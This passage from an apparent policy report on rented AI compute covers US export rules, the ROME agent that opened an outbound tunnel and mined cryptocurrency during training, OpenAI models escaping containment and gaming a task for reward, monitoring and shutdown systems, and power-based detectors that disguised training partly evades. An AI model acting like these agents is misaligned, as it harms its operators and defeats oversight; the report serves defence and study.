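The figures for full fine-tuning are minimums, and a company in a hurry would use more chips. Reinforcement learning also needs chips to run the model on practice tasks. If these runs took 70% of the chips, in line with the cost estimate in the paper on the ROME agent, the trillion-weight job would need about 670 H100s, just under the threshold. The largest jobs would exceed it. Cursor has said that its training system for the first Composer could scale to thousands of GPUs.

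The threshold measures capacity at one time, regardless of how long the customer uses it. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. A customer with 750 H100s would stay below the threshold and could use that many chip-hours in about five months.

BIS also does not make entirely clear whose chips count towards the total. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". A data centre that rented 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms would not need a licence if the total is counted separately for each entity, but would be over the limit if it is counted across companies. Morrison Foerster advises operators to send BIS comments on how the total is calculated.

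The rule covers one kind of split purchase by adding together the capacity of "linked data centres", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A provider that supplies 500 H100s from each of two linked sites is therefore above the threshold. But if a customer rents 500 from each of two unconnected companies, neither company is above it.

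### What the rule leaves unchecked

Whether a provider needs a licence depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets. The rule covers a Shanghai company that wants 1,000 H100s to forecast the weather, but not an Ohio company that uses 10,000 to train an agent to break into hospital networks, although the Ohio company may be committing a crime. BIS can consider the intended use when it reviews an application, but its stated concern is military and intelligence use by foreign powers. The introduction to the rule includes no duty to log an agent's actions, watch for attacks or report an agent that goes wrong.

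The rule would therefore have done little to catch an agent like ROME. It would not normally apply to a small fine-tuning job, even for a Chinese customer, and officials who grant a licence before training starts cannot predict what an agent will try during it.

An identity check is more useful after an incident. If a provider has verified the renter, it can reach someone able to stop the job, and the victim or the police can find out whom to pursue. The new rule improves identity records for some large customers of overseas data centres. It may also lead providers to question customers from elsewhere, because they must establish where a company's ultimate parent is before ruling out the need for a licence.

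Renters should therefore expect to supply an ownership chart and to say whether they will let others use the machines. Use by others matters because the rule covers indirect access. A renter that resells capacity may have to identify its own customers, and a data centre has good reason to require this in the contract.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The 2026 rule still works by controlling the movement of chips. If a US company buys chips from a US seller and installs them in Ohio, it exports nothing, so the rule does not seem to prevent it from renting them to a Chinese customer. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it would let BIS regulate foreigners' internet or cloud access to items that its export rules cover. BIS would then have to write the detailed requirements.

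Supporters of the Act argue that export controls make little sense if a company can rent the chips it is barred from buying. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for organisations that want to get around limits on physical chips. It predicts that the Act will require more know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Egan and Heim's argument about cutting off rented chips also supports the Act.

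The main burdens on cloud companies would be paperwork and lost customers. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects them to need closer background checks, customer verification and records of individual transactions. This would be a big change for a small GPU cloud that opens accounts within minutes. When the Commerce Department proposed identity checks in 2024, trade groups warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the US. That objection is weaker for the most advanced chips now that section 744.24 also applies to foreign data centres. It is more convincing for ordinary foreign companies with small jobs, which might choose a local provider to avoid the checks.

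The Act's scope is also a concern, because US export rules cover much more than AI chips, including a lot of ordinary software, and cloud companies can't yet tell how far BIS would use its new power. The Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges that restricting access to chips involves trade-offs between security, innovation and commercial competitiveness.

The House of Representatives passed the Act on 12 January 2026, but it still needs Senate approval and the president's signature. Morales mentioned a bill that was still pending in the Senate on 17 November, probably this one. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to start again in both chambers.

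## Network alarms and training logs: how the ROME agent was caught

ROME is a coding agent that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained on the company's own cloud service, Alibaba Cloud. During training, it opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Checking the customer's identity would not have helped, because the customer was genuine. The first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which the cloud company runs to inspect network traffic and flag connections that break set rules. The team then needed its own training records to find out that the agent was responsible.

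One section of *Let It Flow*, which the researchers posted on 31 December 2025, describes the case, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. ROME is a fairly small model, with about 30 billion weights, of which it uses about 3 billion at a time.

### From firewall alert to training log

Early one morning, the firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, and the team met urgently. Some alerts were for attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptomining. The team's training curves, which are graphs of how well a model is learning, had shown no sign of a problem.

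The researchers first suspected a mistake in their rules for outgoing traffic, or an intruder. The second guess was sensible because criminals often mine cryptocurrency on machines they have broken into. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a recent version of the crime, in which attackers take over software that connects a company to AWS's AI models. Staff can also install a miner by accident. China's cybersecurity agency, CNCERT, has warned that malicious add-ons for AI tools can trick users into running one (Chang, 2026, *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails*).

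But the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs. A wrong firewall setting could have let this traffic out, but it could not have generated the traffic.

The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own reinforcement-learning traces, which record what the agent did at each step. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the agent's first action to the final score. The researchers found in the logs of those episodes that the agent itself had started the tool calls that led to the connections. The task prompts had not asked for them, and the tasks did not require them.

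The agent's most striking act was to open an outbound tunnel, a connection made from inside a network that lets an outside computer send commands back in. Firewalls usually block connections from outside but allow traffic on connections opened from inside, so a tunnel can bypass much of their protection. The cryptocurrency mining took GPU capacity away from training and raised the team's costs. The researchers also saw a legal and reputational risk.

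The researchers described both acts as "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, meaning steps the model took in pursuit of some other goal. The published evidence for this is thin. Mining does not obviously help an agent repair software, and the researchers do not report that the episodes with mining earned higher scores. Live Science suggests that ROME may have learned about mining from its training data. The team also built many of the agent's tasks from public code, so the agent could have followed instructions that somebody had planted in a file. The researchers do not report whether they ruled this out.

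The timing would match the agent's commands under any of these explanations, so the team could find the responsible episodes without knowing why the agent acted. To choose a lasting fix, however, the team would need to know the cause. It would have to clean up the task files if they contained planted instructions, or change the training if the agent had learned the habit there.

### What the published account leaves out

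The researchers do not say how many servers, alerts or episodes were involved. They also leave out how long the mining lasted, what it cost, who controlled the outside computer and whether anyone used the tunnel. It is unclear whether the firewall blocked the connections or only reported them. Without the full logs, nobody outside the team can repeat the comparison. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered questions from the news site Axios, according to its article *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

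The researchers traced the behaviour to their training servers and to reinforcement-learning episodes, so Live Science was wrong to report that it did not appear during training. The mistake may come from the researchers' remark that the training curves did not provide the first signal.

The case is also weak evidence of how two independent companies would behave, because the team and the cloud belonged to the same corporate group. An outside renter might not have had the firewall if the provider sold it as an optional extra. Under standard terms like those of AWS and CoreWeave, the provider would not have had to investigate the alert. A provider that bans mining might have closed the account, which would have stopped the agent but left the renter with little help in finding the cause. The renter might have hesitated to share traces that contained trade secrets or proof that it had broken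 the contract.

### Joining the two records

A compute provider's firewall log typically contains the server's address, the destination, the time, the amount of data and the rule that the connection broke. It does not contain the agent's task. If many sandboxes share one server's network address, the provider also cannot tell them apart.

The renter has the missing information but no alarm. In ROME's training system, a particularly good source of this information was a relay program that intercepted every request an agent's sandbox sent to the model. Each request included the full history of the episode so far.

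The following timeline is invented and shows how the two records fit together.

| Time (UTC) | Provider's firewall log | Renter's training log |
|---|---|---|
| 03:12:05 | | Episode 4417 starts on server 12. Task: repair a failing test |
| 03:14:31 | | Episode 4417 runs a command that opens a network connection |
| 03:14:32 | Server 12 connects to an unknown outside address | |
| 03:15:10 | | Episode 4422, also on server 12, edits a file |
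| 03:16:02 | | Episode 4417 starts a program unrelated to its task |
| 03:16:04 | Server 12 contacts a known mining service. Alert | |
| 03:21:40 | Traffic to the mining service stops | Episode 4417 ends and its sandbox closes |

The provider can tell from the left-hand log alone that server 12 is mining, but the cause could be a dishonest customer or an intruder. Episode 4417 in the right-hand log is one of thousands and may even have passed its test.

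To join the logs, the renter first converts both to the same time zone and corrects any difference between the clocks. It then lists the episodes active on server 12 at 03:16:04, which are 4417 and 4422. Episode 4417 started a program two seconds before the alert, and the traffic stopped when its sandbox closed. Finally, the renter reads the task and the agent's commands to check whether the task required the connection. If the provider's clock had been a minute slow, its log would have put the alert at 03:15:04, which would have seemed to match the file edit in episode 4422.

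A single match can be a coincidence, especially on a busy server. Suppose server 12 runs eight sandboxes, and each is executing a command 15% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is executing a command at any given moment is 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%. If an intruder were causing the traffic, four alerts would still all coincide with some agent's command about 28% of the time (0.73⁴). But if the renter also records which sandbox opened each connection, it can check that sandbox alone. The chance of four coincidences is then 0.15⁴, or about 1 in 2,000.

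The method can fail if an agent leaves a program running after its episode ends. The program's traffic then coincides with a later episode on the same machine that did not cause it. Deleting each sandbox as soon as its episode ends prevents this, unless the program has escaped the sandbox.

### What a renter should run itself

A renter cannot count on its provider to send an alert, so it needs some controls of its own:

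- It should block outgoing connections by default and permit only a short list of destinations, such as an internal copy of the software packages its agents need. The block has to operate outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot change it. ROME's sandbox software could limit each sandbox's network access in this way, but the researchers do not explain how the traffic got out regardless.
- Each sandbox should have its own passwords and access keys, which expire quickly and open only what the task requires. If all agents share one key, the renter cannot tell which of them used it. OpenAI removed a shared key from its new research jobs in July 2026, after agents had used it to gain administrator access to an internal service.
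- The log for each episode should contain the task, every command and its result, and every outgoing connection. The renter should store it where the agent can't edit it, and keep its clocks synchronised with the provider's.
- A spending limit stops an agent from ordering more machines. It would not have caught ROME, which mined on GPUs that the team was already using.
- Some events should freeze the sandbox automatically, without waiting for a person. They include contact with a known mining service, an unexpected tunnel and an attempt to reach another internal machine.
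- The provider needs the name and telephone number of someone who can stop the job, and of a deputy for nights and holidays.

Most of these controls limit what an agent can do or how long it can run, but the ROME team's published remedies focused on changing the agent itself. The researchers first analysed the logs from their whole dataset and sorted the problems into three groups: harmful actions, failure to stay within set limits, and behaviour that people could not trust or trace.

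The team then built a system that hides hazards in ordinary tasks. In one code-editing task, for example, changing protected system files looks like a shortcut. The hazards can be in the prompt, the files the agent works on or the descriptions of its tools. For each kind of problem, the team also produced episodes in which the agent completes the task safely, and used them in further training.

This training could make misconduct rarer, but the team has not shown by how much. Its published benchmarks cover work in a terminal, tool use and general tasks, and do not test whether ROME still opens tunnels or mines cryptocurrency. Axios and Live Science reported that the team also placed tighter restrictions on the model, but the team's own account of the incident does not mention any. A renter should therefore not assume that better training data alone solved the problem.

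### OpenAI's measures from August 2026

After the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI tightened its research infrastructure and put more weight on containment and monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it announced stronger sandboxes for any job that runs model-written code, and network controls designed so that breaking into one job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. For risky jobs, it described two separate layers of network limits, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster.

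OpenAI already monitored its most important training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as its Sol model. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or piece of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which check the agent's reasoning and actions for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. By October there were four automated layers before human review, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

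OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. In the most serious cases, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the job. A harmful episode could therefore continue for an hour after detection without anyone missing a target. Still, a renter of any size could copy the rule of pausing a job when in doubt.

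OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, though this varies widely between jobs. At that rate, monitoring a $100,000 reinforcement-learning job would cost about $14,000 if running the model takes 70% of the budget. A small renter could save money by recording everything and using a model to review only the episodes that opened a network connection, but would then miss harm that involves no connection.

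OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the July intrusion reached the victim's systems. The monitoring was tested in a real incident on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The model used the gap to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the alert came within 15 minutes, meeting the 30-minute target for detection, and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

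OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central off switch that the company introduced in November. The system tracks every research job that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the software that runs the model refuses the job's next request. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until it is working again.

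This design stops the model from issuing new commands, but a program that the agent had already started, such as a miner like ROME's, could keep running. A renter that copies the design should therefore also shut down the sandbox and cut its network connections.

### Where network alarms fail

An agent can do harm through a destination that the firewall permits. Tencent, another Chinese technology company, admitted that agents it was testing had made more than 2,600 attempts in 11 days to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service. *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (Amir, 2026) reports that they were trying to find out which gate people use at a zoo. Each visit to a public map website looks like ordinary browsing, so a firewall that allows web access would let it through. A limit on the number of requests to each site would be more useful. An agent may also be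 able to reach the internet through a permitted internal service, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Encryption hides the content of a connection from the firewall, but not its destination, timing or size. Mining is easy to recognise when a server contacts a known mining pool, a service that divides the work among many machines and shares out the proceeds. If the same messages travel through an encrypted tunnel to an unknown computer, the firewall may record only a long connection. Blocking every destination that is not on an approved list works better in this case because it does not depend on recognising the traffic. Providers can rarely impose such a rule on all their customers, but a renter knows which destinations its own job needs.

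Some harm happens entirely within the training job. OpenAI found that one agent, asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original, had exploited a flaw in the task's set-up to access it. The agent copied the original into its answer and received a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. An agent could also delete its renter's files or put a security flaw into the code it is writing. The provider's firewall would not detect any of this, and only the renter's own logs and tests could reveal it.

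An alarm is also useless if nobody acts on it. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the intrusion, a security tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the scanning to a test of the models' hacking abilities and advised that the test could continue. Scanning is easy to dismiss during such a test, just as heavy GPU use is during training. A renter can reduce this risk by listing in advance the connections each job should make, so that the person on call can check the alert against the list. It can also ask the provider to send a test alert at night, and time how long someone takes to stop the job.

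## Telling from power and usage signals what a rented GPU is doing

A firewall does not flag a job that opens no unusual connections. The provider may still be able to tell roughly what the job is, because a GPU training a model uses electricity and memory in a different pattern from one answering questions or mining cryptocurrency. Workload classification means inferring the kind of job from telemetry (measurements such as power draw and utilisation) without reading the customer's code or data.

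Researchers published three hardware tests of the idea in 2026, and the detectors in all three recognised nearly all ordinary training. The tests did not examine whether detectors could tell harmful training from harmless training, and they did not include reinforcement learning, the method that produced the ROME agent.

### Why training and inference leave different traces

Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time. The GPU must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token, so memory speed usually limits how fast the model can generate the answer.

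Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples, much as it reads a prompt. In the backward pass, the training program works out how each weight contributed to the errors, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The optimiser then updates the weights. For the same number of tokens, training therefore needs about three times as much energy as inference, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026).

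The optimiser update is the easiest part to recognise. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current flowing into an NVIDIA H200 and saw a brief, deep dip during each update. They attribute the dip to the GPU spending most of the update moving numbers to and from memory.

Training on many GPUs also makes the power draw of the whole group rise and fall about once a second, because the GPUs compute together and then pause to exchange results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested on simulated data whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect this rhythm. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

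That would help little with customised training. In the simulation, a single large run accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. Small fine-tuning jobs ran in the background with or without it, and the method did not try to detect them. A provider has to measure the server or the individual chips to check a renter with eight GPUs.

### From declaration to follow-up

Suppose a customer rents eight GPUs and tells the provider that they will run a chatbot. With Rahman and Tajdari's method, the check would work like this:

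1. The provider records the declaration, which in this case is inference.
2. A monitoring program reads nine counters on each GPU once a second. They cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server.
3. The program cuts the readings into 30-second windows and calculates 166 numbers, called features, for each window. Most are simple statistics such as the average and spread of each counter. Others measure patterns over time, such as how regularly the power draw repeats.
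4. A classifier compares the features with those of jobs it has already seen. Here it is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each ask a series of yes-or-no questions and then vote. One forest decides whether the job is AI at all, and a second decides whether an AI job is training or inference.
5. The result is a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the GPU is training a model. The provider chooses the score at which it wants an alarm.
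6. If the alarm contradicts the declaration, a member of staff looks at the account and asks the customer to explain.

Patterns over time matter because different workloads can have the same average power draw. A GPU that alternates between 700 watts for two seconds and 400 watts for two seconds averages 550 watts, the same as a chatbot server that stays close to 550 all day, but only the first has a four-second cycle. The second forest uses only the shape of the readings, not their absolute levels.

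A simpler rule, based only on how much arithmetic the GPU does for each byte it fetches from memory, would not be enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 and calculated this ratio for each. In 101 of them, it fell within the range typical of training.

### How often the classifiers were right

For the June 2026 study, Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific computing, video rendering and 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining. The classifier correctly identified 98.2% of runs it had not learned from. It recognised 98.9% of training runs (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs as training (its false-positive rate).

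Nearly half of the training runs were disguised as something else. The classifier detected an average of 95.2% of runs that used a kind of disguise it had not been trained on, excluding disguises whose designers had studied the classifier. It detected between 43% and 87% of runs that used those disguises, which were the hardest in the study. Once it had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected every run disguised that way.

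These results assume that the customer cannot tamper with the counters, which is more realistic in a managed cluster than on a bare-metal server.

Gargiulo and Kulp's September 2026 study avoids this problem by measuring from outside. They clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200 and took ten million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 open language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on.

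They also recorded four kinds of disguised training. The detector caught at least 99% of three kinds when each was new to it, and 48–88% of the fourth. A further test raised the last figure to at least 98%. In the models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report slowdowns, the disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so a renter using one would pay for many more GPU-hours.

An outside inspector would need permission to attach such a sensor and would probably have to watch over it. A compute provider already controls the building but would still have to install and maintain the sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp tested theirs on only one GPU.

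Both studies may overstate how well a classifier would work on unfamiliar customers. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published detectors on new recordings from the same type of GPU. The version trained to resist disguises misclassified all ordinary prompt reading as training. The other version misclassified only 2.4% of it but completely missed one hidden training run. A provider could not have predicted these results from the detectors alone.

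### Comparing a job with recordings of declared work

Kimpson's own method, published in November 2026, needs no examples of training. The provider first records the GPU's current while the customer does the work it has declared. A program learns the normal range from these recordings, and a second set determines how unusual a reading must be to count as suspicious. The monitor raises an alarm if three out of five consecutive five-second windows look unlike the declared work.

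In the test, the declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. The method flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in a day of recordings, typically about three seconds after each began.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the GPU was idle for more than eight of those hours and generated tokens for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms while the GPU was generating tokens, but that period was too short to rule out a rate of about six an hour on a working chatbot.

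The method also depends on complete recordings. In one trial, the program learned only from recordings of token generation, but the recordings used to set the alarm level also included idle time. The program scored idle time as so unusual that the alarm level rose above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training, yet it seemed to be working perfectly because it raised no false alarms. Kimpson recommends testing the alarm with known training jobs, including some that closely resemble the declared work, because a faulty monitor may still catch the obvious ones.

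Recordings from a single day are not enough either. When Kimpson based the check on about four minutes of token generation, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A renter that changes models every week would have to keep supplying new recordings. The test used one small model, with 168 million weights, on one GPU, so it is unclear how much a renter with dozens of models would need to record.

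### False alarms among 10,000 jobs

Even with a false-positive rate of 3.06%, most alarms could be false, because most jobs that customers declare as something other than training probably are something else. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 such jobs and 100 of them are actually training. At the rates from the June study, the classifier would find 99 of the 100. It would also flag 3.06% of the 9,900 correctly declared jobs, which is 303. Only 99 of the 402 alarms, or about one in four, would be right.

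The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how many customers make false declarations:

| Training jobs among 10,000 declared as non-training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |

This calculation assumes the training jobs are ordinary and undisguised. If all 100 used the hardest disguises in the June study, the classifier would detect between 43 and 87 of them, and only 12–22% of the alarms would be correct.

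It also treats the published rates as rates per job, although Rahman and Tajdari measured them per 30-second window. A ten-hour job contains 1,200 windows, so an honest one would produce about 37 false alarms if errors were random. A provider that reacted to the first alarm would question nearly every customer with a long job. It could avoid almost all of these mistakes by waiting until most of the windows looked like training.

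Errors probably cluster on certain jobs, such as servers that read long prompts all day. If 3.06% of honest jobs always looked like training and the rest never did, the figures in the table would be correct. The true error rate could be lower for familiar work, because Rahman and Tajdari report no errors on new runs of undisguised jobs once the classifier had learned from all nine GPU models. It could be higher on a busy cloud, because their tests did not include large-scale data processing or servers that answer many users at once.

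A provider can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score, but it will then miss more training. If a stricter setting found 90 of the 100 training jobs and flagged 0.3% of the honest jobs, it would produce 90 correct alarms and about 30 false ones. These two rates are invented. Rahman and Tajdari expect compute providers to prefer a stricter setting than a regulator would, to avoid bothering legitimate customers.

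Even with the published rates, the classifier narrows the search from 10,000 jobs to about 400. That is useful if a false alarm leads to a polite question, but much less useful if it leads to an automatic shutdown.

### Low-rank adaptation and reinforcement learning

Low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small adapter, accounts for only 42 of the 1,404 runs in the June study. But Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 170 examples, ten for each of their 17 models, and Kimpson also included some. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that a detector can recognise ordinary low-rank adaptation, at least on a single server.

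Low-rank adaptation is still harder to spot than full fine-tuning. Its update step changes far fewer weights, so it finishes sooner. The backward pass is also shorter, because the program does not calculate changes for the original weights. In both the June and September studies, the disguised jobs with the lowest detection rates used low-rank adaptation. Kimpson did not test disguised jobs that used it.

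None of the three studies lists reinforcement learning among its workloads. This is a serious gap for agents trained to use tools, because most of their training looks like inference. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generating attempts took 84% of training time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model.

The two kinds of work may take turns on the same GPUs or run on separate ones. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes both arrangements. If the GPUs are shared and updates take up 9% of a ten-hour job, only about 108 of its 1,200 windows would contain training. A provider that waited for most windows to show training would wrongly conclude that the customer was running a chatbot.

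When separate GPUs generate attempts and update the weights, the usual difference in power can reverse. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) examines the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 models. During reinforcement learning, the GPUs that generated attempts drew about 600 watts each, and their work was "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". The GPUs that updated the weights drew 130–220 watts, because they spent about three-quarters of the time waiting.

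Kimpson's method might work better if the provider could record a reinforcement-learning job and treat it as the declared work. But the model's answers become longer or shorter as training proceeds, which changes the pattern of power use. Renters may also change the pattern for innocent reasons, such as saving energy. Sharma and colleagues cut GPU energy use per token by up to 28% by lowering clock speeds, with little slowdown. A detector would have to treat such changes as normal.

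*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the boundary between training and inference may stop being reliable as the two become more alike. That boundary is already blurred for reinforcement learning.

### Harmful and harmless training look the same

Two renters might fine-tune the same base model on the same number of examples of the same length, one using conversations with a bank's customers and the other using instructions for breaking into hospital networks. Their GPUs would do the same sequence of calculations on different numbers. The counters record how hard the chips work, not what the numbers mean, so a provider would have no practical way to use them to tell which renter is dangerous. Rahman and Tajdari present this limit as an advantage, because the monitoring does not expose trade secrets.

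Most companies that rent GPUs for customised training have no reason to hide that they are training. If a renter declares a training job and the classifier labels it as training, the provider learns nothing about the agent that the job will produce.

The classifier is more useful when the kind of work itself matters. It could expose a customer who declares video rendering but trains a language model. It would help less with the US export rule's exception for recommender systems, because it would return "training" for both a recommender and an agent.

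The readings might also help detect cryptocurrency mining. If a renter has declared a training job and the readings show hours of non-AI work, the provider has good reason to contact the renter. But the June classifier puts mining in the same category as rendering and scientific computing, so it could not tell the provider which of these was running. None of the three studies measured how well a detector would notice mining during a reinforcement-learning job, as in the ROME case.

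Similarly, an alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran non-AI programs not on the list. It also flagged test runs that ran training steps but discarded every update, so an alarm does not prove that the customer changed a model.

Power readings can also help estimate how much computing a customer has done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation consistent with a given power record. This could help enforce a limit on very large training runs, but it would do little about small fine-tuning jobs.

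### Proof from the hardware itself

Better chips could make the readings harder to fake. Rahman and Tajdari list what a dependable system would need if the person running the machine might cheat. The counters would have to reach the monitoring program by a route nobody can alter. The chip would sign each reading with a built-in key to prevent anyone from substituting old readings from a permitted job. The machine would also check at start-up that the monitoring program was genuine.

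*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses more ambitious designs, some of which build on confidential computing (hardware that keeps data hidden from the cloud operator during processing). A chip could produce a verifiable report of how much computing a training job used, which data it used or which training method the renter chose, without revealing the job's contents. The renter might then prove that it had trained only on a dataset an auditor had approved, which power readings cannot show.

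These designs are not ready for a provider to use. O'Gara and colleagues list privacy, cost, the variety of chips and networks, and protection against physical tampering as open problems. They also want the mechanisms to apply only to the few companies that train the most advanced models, not to the many smaller users of AI chips, who do most customised training.

### Whether any provider uses these classifiers

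No compute provider is publicly known to use workload classification to look for dangerous AI training, though one could be doing so privately. Rahman and Tajdari discuss such use by cloud companies only as a possibility. They cite a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud that found different power patterns in training and inference, but that study was done for energy planning.

CCIA, a technology trade group, and other associations told the US government in their *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that cloud providers "do not readily have access" to information on customers' AI training practices. The US-China Business Council (USCBC) likewise wrote that providers generally cannot see customers' workloads, for privacy and security reasons. These trade groups were objecting to the January 2024 proposal that would have made providers report certain training runs, so they had an interest in stressing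 how little providers know. Their statements also concern what providers ordinarily see, and do not rule out inferring the type of job from power use.

Commercial products also seem some way off for inference. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to oversee AI models in use, rates monitoring power and cost during inference as "speculative" and lists no vendor that sells it.

Providers have little commercial reason to be the first to classify customers' workloads. Every false alarm means questioning a paying customer, and the standard rental terms do not oblige providers to look for misuse. The easiest place to start would be a managed cluster, where a provider such as CoreWeave already monitors the health of the GPUs. The provider could run a classifier for several months without acting on the results, count how often they differed from what customers had declared, and use those figures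 to decide when an alarm should lead to a call to the customer.

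## Checks on data and models in managed training services

A company that runs a managed training service can read the training examples, which power readings do not reveal. It often also holds the base model, runs the training job and hosts the finished model, so it can reject the data, test the model or switch it off.

This greater control is a good reason to expect more of managed services, but their promises differ. OpenAI says it tests every finished model from its supervised fine-tuning service and blocks those that fail. Thinking Machines, which runs Tinker, has the right to monitor its customers but no obligation to.

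### Uploading data or writing the training loop

In the older type of service, such as OpenAI's, the provider runs the whole job, so it can add one check before training starts and another before anyone uses the model.

Tinker became generally available on 12 December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). Its users write the training loop themselves. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by VentureBeat, estimated that they keep about 90% of the control over the algorithm and avoid about 90% of the trouble of running the hardware.

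Checks are harder to time in this design because there may be no complete dataset to screen in advance. A customer may send small batches for days and choose each one after seeing how the model handled the last. The provider would have to scan batches as they arrive and test the adapter before letting the customer download it.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that hosted fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than a service that only answers prompts, but carries less risk than publishing the weights, because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. That argument is weaker if the base model's weights are already public. A customer who downloads an adapter for such a model can run the two together elsewhere, and the provider can no longer revoke access.

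### One job from sign-up to shutdown

Suppose an insurance company wants a model to answer questions about its policies, and has 5,000 past conversations with customers to train it on.

The first possible check is on the customer's account. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (January 2026) require customers to give accurate account information and to confirm that they are not on US or similar sanctions lists, and that nobody on those lists owns half or more of the company. The terms do not commit Thinking Machines to verifying these statements. OpenAI would turn the insurer away if it were a new customer. Since 2 July 2026, OpenAI has also refused new jobs from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. These refusals keep out unknown customers, though OpenAI is making them to close the service rather than to vet anyone.

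The next check is on the training examples. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how its AI platform, now called Foundry, scans them for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and they do not pay for a rejected job. The insurer's job could fail for innocent reasons, since conversations about life insurance may mention suicide. Tinker's terms forbid uploading legally protected information such as health or financial details, so the insurer would have to remove these before using that service.

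OpenAI's customers have met similar obstacles. Thread titles from 2025 on OpenAI's community forum include complaints that OpenAI rejected training files as unsafe, including one file that had passed its public moderation tool. Screening examples individually can also miss harmful training, because a model can learn harmful behaviour from a dataset in which no single example looks dangerous.

A provider that runs its own algorithm can also limit the training method. For example, it might refuse a grader that rewards an agent for bypassing a security control, even if every prompt looked harmless. Tinker's customers write the method themselves, so Thinking Machines would have to infer their aim from the instructions they send.

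### Testing the finished model

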